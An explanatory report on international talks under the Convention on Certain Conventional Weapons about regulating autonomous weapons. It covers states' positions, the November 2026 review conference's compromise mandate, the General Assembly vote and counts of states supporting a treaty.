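Britain supports the overall structure of the text. It says people make the legal judgements and then apply them through controls on the weapon and on where and how forces use it. It warned against concentrating on a single moment in a weapon's life. It wanted a new mandate with broad support, and in its September statement it neither demanded nor rejected binding rules.

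Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal duties, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also insisted that each state review new weapons only according to its own obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires its members to conduct such reviews.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty, with the adopted elements as a starting point and its two proposed bans added.

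### The review conference of November 2026

The experts had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules.

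The proposal failed. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. A News reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

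Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that it was replaced with "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said "elaborate", which may be a different translation of the same word. Either word lets states that want a treaty treat the next two years as time to draft one, while opponents can say they never agreed to negotiate.

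Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views have merit. The 2021 mandate gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals, whereas they now have to produce an instrument and can start from agreed elements. But any decision on the instrument's legal nature also requires consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a treaty in 2028.

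A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Even if the experts finish on time and agree on a protocol, it could hardly take effect before 2029, more than two years after the U.S. Air Force ordered its first uncrewed combat aircraft into production.

### What the October vote adds

A month before the conference, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly votes by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution there, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

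The figure shows wide support, but the 163 governments may not all want a treaty of the kind the ICRC proposes, because "instrument" can also mean a political declaration. In the previous year's resolution, 80/57, the UN General Assembly included passages that almost any government could accept. It reaffirmed that nobody may use weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and recognised that new technologies might sometimes help to protect civilians.

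Counts within the CCW are smaller and more specific. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 member states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 70 in September, which is 55% of the 128 members. In 2021 it had counted 40 countries in favour of new law. These counts don't measure exactly the same thing, but support has clearly grown. That growth puts pressure on the opponents, but they still have a veto because the CCW decides by consensus.

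States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. Russia calls discussions in other forums counterproductive. India values the CCW for including the major military powers and warns against parallel sets of rules. South Africa wants negotiations but also prefers to keep them in the CCW, because it fears that splitting them across several forums would deepen divisions. A separate treaty could be stricter and might come sooner, but the United States, Russia and China could stay out of it, as they have with the 1997 mine ban.
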